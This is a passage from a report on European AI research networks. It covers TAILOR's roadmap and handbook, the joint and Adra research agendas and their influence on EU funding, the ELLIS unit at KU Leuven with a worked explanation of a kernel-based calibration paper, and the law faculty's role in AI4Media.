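Foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, were not prominent when TAILOR wrote its proposal. Stanford researchers coined the term only in the summer of 2021. The roadmap added a chapter on them, with language models such as GPT-3 as the main example.

They thought that language models could not make "even very simple deductions", partly because nobody had integrated them with formal representations of knowledge. Later models have proved them wrong about the deductions. AIhub reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, produced with the help of an AI model. Their explanation has not held up well either, since developers improved the models' reasoning largely through further training, not by connecting them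 to formal knowledge bases.

The chapter's criticism of opacity has held up better. Researchers can now tell what many parts of a neural network respond to, but they can seldom fully explain why a model gave a particular answer. A model's results can also be hard to follow. In a headline, AIhub called Alpöge's work "a proof no human can read". TAILOR also objected that evaluations of language models usually gave a final score and left out the actual errors. This omission still matters for translation, where convincing text can be full of hidden errors, as AIhub warned in another headline from November 2026.

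TAILOR cited a report that a single training run of GPT-3 had cost $12 million. It argued in 2022 that no single university could train such models and that Europe should pool its experts and supercomputers. Models of a given ability have become much cheaper to use, but developing the most advanced ones takes enormous computing power. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reported that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about EUR 30 billion. The plan follows much the same reasoning as TAILOR's proposal, on a far larger scale.

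Europe also still depends on foreign firms, as the leading AI developers are American and Chinese. According to The Next Web (2026), a EUR 307 million round of EU funding in January 2026 was meant to let Europeans develop AI without relying on outside technology giants. The European Commission's 2025 *European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* includes plans for European scientific models. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, says that RAISE, a planned EU resource for AI in science, could establish European AI sovereignty if the Commission designs it well.

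### The Handbook of Trustworthy AI

TAILOR's other reference work is a handbook, an online encyclopaedia of the field's terms. Francesca Pratesi of Italy's National Research Council explains in CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust* that researchers lacked common terms and definitions, which the handbook was meant to provide. It follows the same six dimensions as the roadmap and includes summaries and examples for beginners and further reading for specialists.

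According to Heintz (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, thirty people contributed to TAILOR's handbook, a dictionary of technical terms, and the project set up a process for using the material to improve Wikipedia. TAILOR planned one version for June 2022 and another for June 2024. The European Commission lists the handbook among success stories "that improve citizens' lives". It met a need, because participants in the mobility workshop had asked for European initiatives to use the same terms.

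### The joint agenda of 2023 and 2024

By 2023 AI4Media, ELISE, HumanE-AI-Net and TAILOR had each published an agenda. They then wrote a joint one with two newer networks, ELSA, which works on secure and safe AI, and euROBIN, which works on robotics (AI-on-Demand Platform, *The Joint Strategic Research Agenda (SRA)*, 2023). TAILOR and ELISE led the work (CORDIS, *Value and Impact through Synergy, Interaction and coOperation of Networks of AI*). The two projects came from camps that had failed to agree on a joint proposal in 2019.

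The networks and the Commission launched the first version in Brussels on 4 July 2023. The 2024 version has nine research challenges. The European Commission's two examples are using AI and robotics to accelerate research and innovation, and building the technical foundations of trustworthy AI. The networks also added a priority on safe, reliable and trustworthy foundation models, including the models' effect on AI research and their compliance with regulation. TAILOR's roadmap, by contrast, had a chapter on these models but no recommendation.

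The first version then served as input for the agenda of Adra, according to CORDIS's *European Learning and Intelligent Systems Excellence*. Adra is the Commission's private partner in this field, so its agenda is closer to the money. Heintz, Belbachir and Curry (2024), in *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027*, set out six "big tickets" for EU funding:

- technological foundations;
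- effective and trustworthy general-purpose systems;
- a common framework for data and models;
- smarter robots;
- AI, data and robotics for the sciences;
- tools for complying with regulation.

They also included a section on a European AI moonshot, which CLAIRE and euRobotics had proposed in November 2023. Schoenauer was one of the contributors. Nobody from KU Leuven is on the list of editors and contributors.

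### Influence on EU funding

The Commission has used Adra's agenda to help set the topics of at least one funding call. In 2022 it invited proposals for research that would complement the existing networks of excellence, and the topics included the priorities in the partnership's latest agenda, according to the call text on CORDIS. The partnership had published its previous agenda in September 2020, with Milano among the editors. The agenda used in the call was older than both TAILOR's roadmap and the joint one.

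For 2025 and 2026, the evidence is that the subjects are similar. HaDEA (2026), the EU agency that manages many digital research projects, describes a project called TRUMAN that deals with threats to security, privacy and fairness from data collection through to deployment. This would fit TAILOR's recommendations well, and the January 2026 funding fits the roadmap's comments on European sovereignty. But the expert group had asked for privacy and fairness in 2019, and the Commission had its own political reasons for wanting independence from foreign firms. A topic that the networks proposed before the Commission took it up would be more convincing evidence. Hybrid AI, which combines learning with other methods, looks like a natural candidate given Leuven's work, but it was already in the 2022 call.

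The agendas would also have more influence if they were more specific about priorities and timing. TAILOR's twelve recommendations have no ranking or budgets, and "short term" and "long term" have no dates. The draft acknowledges that both priorities and timing needed more discussion, and promises a clear plan in the second and final version. In December 2024, more than three months after the project ended, AI4Europe's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030* (2024) still presented the first version.

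The agendas probably lack priorities partly because the people who write them also apply for the money, and so have little reason to tell the Commission what not to fund. Members of each work package or network want their own field included, and a text that six networks have to accept tends to grow. Heintz coordinated TAILOR, which co-led the joint agenda, and then edited Adra's agenda, to which the joint one contributed. The EU funded this last step too, through the support project behind Adra-e's *Actionable recommendations and support for updating the SRIDA* (2025). This is not improper, since the Commission needs advice from people who know the field.

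The number of agendas has grown to at least eight, including the joint agenda and Adra's. ELSA's agenda sets out three major challenges, according to CISPA's *ELSA publishes strategic research agenda*. ELIAS (2025), a later network, published its agenda in October 2025, with five pillars that range from a sustainable planet to entrepreneurship.

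## The ELLIS unit in Leuven and KU Leuven's other network seats, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, while CLAIRE was negotiating over what became the TAILOR proposal, KU Leuven also applied to host an ELLIS unit, a local group of researchers that joins the network after a review. ELLIS received 28 proposals from 13 countries and announced on 11 December that it had chosen 17, including Leuven's (ELLIS, 2019). To avoid conflicts of interest, only scientists from other countries reviewed each proposal.

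ELLIS accepted 61 per cent of the proposals at once and kept others under review, including those from Cambridge and the Italian Institute of Technology. Both institutions had joined by 15 September 2020, when ELLIS inaugurated 30 units in an online ceremony, according to Cyber Valley's *ELLIS inaugurates 30 research units at leading institutions across Europe* (2020). The computer-vision researcher Matthew Blaschko headed the Leuven unit.

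ELLIS gives the unit's founding date on its website as 1 January 2019, almost a year before the selection. Its *Annual Report 2025* gives January 2020, which is much more plausible.

Each applicant pledged at least EUR 1.5 million a year of local funding for at least five years, with 20 per cent reserved for exchanges, workshops and joint programmes. For Leuven this meant at least EUR 7.5 million, including EUR 1.5 million for network activities. The applicants, not ELLIS, provided the money, and not all of it had to be new. Under the current rules, a unit can count grants and industry funds towards its budget, and ELLIS expects at least EUR 500,000 a year to consist of permanent researchers' salaries.

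### What a unit must have and what it offers

ELLIS's *Call for Proposals* (2025) sets out the current rules for units. A unit's director must be an ELLIS Fellow or Scholar. Fellows are outstanding senior researchers, and Scholars are usually assistant professors within ten years of their doctorate. A unit at an existing institution needs at least five researchers who lead their own groups, three of them at Fellow or Scholar level. No gender should make up more than 85 per cent of its Fellows and Scholars. The unit also needs a coordinator, preferably at least half-time, and pays ELLIS EUR 20,000 a year. Its researchers must review proposals for the network, and ELLIS expects each group leader to supervise or co-supervise at least one of its doctoral students.

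A committee of ELLIS Fellows evaluates new units. The Fellows are well placed to judge machine learning, but they will probably favour the kinds of research they do themselves.

In return, a unit gets access to the network's people and events. The most concrete benefit is the doctoral programme. On its academic track, which 84 per cent of the candidates follow, each student has supervisors in two European countries and spends at least six months with the second supervisor. Students can apply through an annual call, which usually accepts fewer than one in ten. Members can also nominate a student who has published as first author in a leading venue. The programme admitted 103 doctoral students in 2025.

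One such student, Anna Bavaresco of the University of Amsterdam, came to KU Leuven on an exchange. She was the first author, with 19 co-authors, of a study that compared the judgements of eleven language models with those of people on 20 datasets. The idea came from discussions at an ELLIS workshop in 2024. A network can make such projects easier, although no member of the Leuven unit was an author of this one.

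### People and themes

ELLIS (2026) still listed Blaschko as the unit's leader, and Jens Bürger as its coordinator, in the annual report it published in July 2026. The unit had seven members from KU Leuven and VIB.AI, the AI centre of a Flemish life-sciences institute. They included Johan Suykens and Pedro Gonçalves, who works on models of the brain. According to the *Members* page of the Leuven.AI institute, Blaschko and Suykens also have roles there, and Blaschko co-leads its machine learning and data science group.

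De Raedt is an ELLIS Fellow too, according to ELLIS, but a Fellow need not belong to a unit. ELLIS also has a research programme on symbolic and interpretable machine learning, which covers De Raedt's subject, neurosymbolic AI. One of the programme's directors, Kristian Kersting of Darmstadt, led a task in De Raedt's work package in TAILOR.

The Leuven unit has four research themes:

- machine learning foundations;
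- computer vision and natural language processing;
- biomedical applications;
- machine learning hardware and efficiency.

Trustworthy AI is not among them, whereas the units in Alicante and Edinburgh both name it. At least one member of the Leuven unit has worked on fairness, though. ELLIS lists two papers from 2025 that members of the unit wrote with members of units abroad. In one, Suykens and colleagues, including Volkan Cevher of the Lausanne unit, looked for a faster way to sort data into clusters under fairness constraints. The other, by Gonçalves and researchers in Tübingen, is about simulating neurons.

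### Calibration

Blaschko's group also works on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. DeepProbLog and the safety shields need well-calibrated probabilities to give reliable results. Calibration is different from accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

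Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 48 of them right, or 80 per cent. It gives the other 40 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 26 right, or 65 per cent. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and their average, weighted by the number of answers, is the calibration error:

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Real models report many different confidence levels, so researchers usually sort the answers into bins, such as all those between 80 and 100 per cent. Wide bins can hide errors. If half the answers in this bin have 82 per cent confidence and are right 92 per cent of the time, and the other half have 98 per cent confidence and are right 88 per cent of the time, both averages are 90 per cent and the measured error is zero. If the bins are narrow, each may hold so few answers that chance produces an apparent error. A perfectly calibrated model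 that gives five answers with 80 per cent confidence will get all five right about a third of the time, and its confidence will then look too low.

Kernel estimation estimates how often the model is right at a given confidence without using fixed bins. It averages the results of the other answers, giving more weight to those with similar confidence. The bandwidth determines how quickly the weight falls as the difference in confidence grows. If the bandwidth is too small, the estimate depends on one or two answers, and if it is too large, real differences disappear. The standard method chooses the bandwidth that best describes how the model's confidence levels are distributed, without taking into account whether the answers were right.

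Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko (2026), in *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration*, proposed a method that does use the results. It starts from the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is 90 per cent confident and right 80 per cent of the time, its average loss is

0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17.

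This loss has two parts. The squared calibration error is (0.8 − 0.9)² = 0.01. The other part, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, is uncertainty that would remain even if the model's confidence were correct. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, had already shown that researchers can estimate the second part and subtract it from the total to get the calibration error.

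For each possible bandwidth, Zhou and colleagues estimate both parts for every answer and compare their sum with the actual loss. Random noise in the estimates makes the first part too large and the second too small by the same amount, so on average it cancels out of the sum. For a yes-or-no question, the difference between the estimated and the actual loss simplifies to

(1 − 2f) × (r − y),

where f is the probability the model gives to "yes", r is the estimated frequency of "yes" among similar cases, and y is 1 if the answer is in fact "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The method therefore favours the bandwidth at which similar cases best predict the one left out. Cases in which the model is confident count most, and cases at exactly 50 per cent do not count at all.

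The researchers first tested the method on artificial data with 4 to 32 categories and known true probabilities. It gave the best estimates when they checked the probability of each category separately. They then tested it on 16 existing models that classify images or product reviews. The table shows one model for each of the four data sets. The figures are the average distance between the estimated calibration error and a reference value, multiplied by 100, for samples of 20,000 cases.

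| Data and model | 15 equal bins | Kernel, standard bandwidth | Kernel, new bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, VGG-16 | 0.06 | 1.15 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 images, PreResNet-20 | 1.55 | 9.03 | 0.85 |
| Amazon reviews, BERT | 2.07 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet images, ViT-Base | 9.86 | 28.76 | 4.27 |

The new bandwidth gave better results than the standard one for all 16 models. Simple bins were still better for VGG-16 on both CIFAR data sets, so the more complicated method is not always worth using.

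These comparisons are less independent than they look. Nobody knows the true calibration error of a real model, so Zhou and colleagues took the reference values from their own method, applied to their largest data set. If the method has a bias that remains in large samples, the table would not show it. The artificial data are better evidence because the true value was known. On those data, kernel ridge regression did better when the researchers checked the probabilities of many categories jointly, but it takes much more computation. Doubling the data makes it take about eight times as long, compared with four times for Zhou and colleagues' kernel method.

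All three researchers work at KU Leuven. They thank Flemish funders, the China Scholarship Council and the European supercomputing programme EuroHPC, but not ELLIS. The paper is good evidence of the unit director's research, but it provides no evidence that the network made that research possible.

### Renewal and growth

ELLIS units have to reapply after five years. In April 2026, ELLIS announced that it had extended 25 of them (ELLIS, 2026). It judged their achievements and plans, size, scientific quality, gender diversity, part in the doctoral programme, contribution to the ELLIS Society and joint research with others in the network. The extension is for another five years, according to *Successful Extension of the ELLIS Unit Freiburg* (Scheuer, 2026). The Units Committee makes a recommendation and the ELLIS Board decides, according to the Modena ELLIS Unit's notice.

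Leuven was probably among the 25, based on strong but circumstantial evidence. ELLIS shows the announcement on the Leuven unit's page, next to the 2019 and 2020 announcements of Leuven's selection and inauguration.

ELLIS has grown much faster than its Leuven unit. It had 274 members in 2019 and 1,942 at the end of 2025. By then it had about 40 units and two larger institutes, spread across 17 countries. Only 763 members belonged to one of these sites, an average of about 17 per site. Leuven's unit has seven members, more than the units in Freiburg and Linz but far fewer than those in Paris and Amsterdam, which each have more than 40. Leuven hosted none of the summer and winter schools that ELLIS lists for 2025 and did not take part in either of that year's two series of local research events.

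ELLIS is now trying to build larger centres. Its long-term goal is a set of institutes with strong national funding, like those in Tübingen and Finland, and it expects some units to grow to at least ten group leaders and 50 to 100 people. Units no longer have to be in one city. In 2026 ELLIS announced seven new or enlarged units, and the units in Prague and Copenhagen became national ones. None of the seven is in Belgium, although Belgium was among the countries with the most nominees for Fellow and Scholar in 2025. A Belgian unit with Leuven as a partner would fit the new rules and be an obvious way for a small unit to reach the size ELLIS now wants.

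### The law faculty in AI4Media

KU Leuven also took part in AI4Media, the network of excellence on AI for the media, through the law faculty's Centre for IT and IP Law, which AI4Media lists as a partner. Idiap's *AI4MEDIA* shows that the Flemish broadcaster VRT was also a partner and that the project ran from September 2020 to August 2024, the same four years as TAILOR.

The project produced more than 430 publications, according to CORDIS's *A European Excellence Centre for Media, Society and Democracy*. Its legal work included an overview of EU policy and regulation on AI, an analysis of the legal and ethical framework for trusted AI, and a study of how far platforms are responsible for content that others post. Leuven's law centre most likely contributed to this work, which matches its expertise in data protection, media law and AI, but its exact task is uncertain because CORDIS credits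 the results to the project as a whole. The centre's participation shows that KU Leuven also contributed to the legal side of trustworthy AI, which the technical research in TAILOR and the ELLIS unit hardly addresses.

It is unclear whether KU Leuven was also a partner in ELISE, HumanE-AI-Net, ELSA or ELIAS. Having an ELLIS unit does not show that the university was a partner even in ELISE, the project closest to ELLIS. ELISE had its own consortium and grew to 70 partners, 23 of which organised its activities, according to CORDIS.
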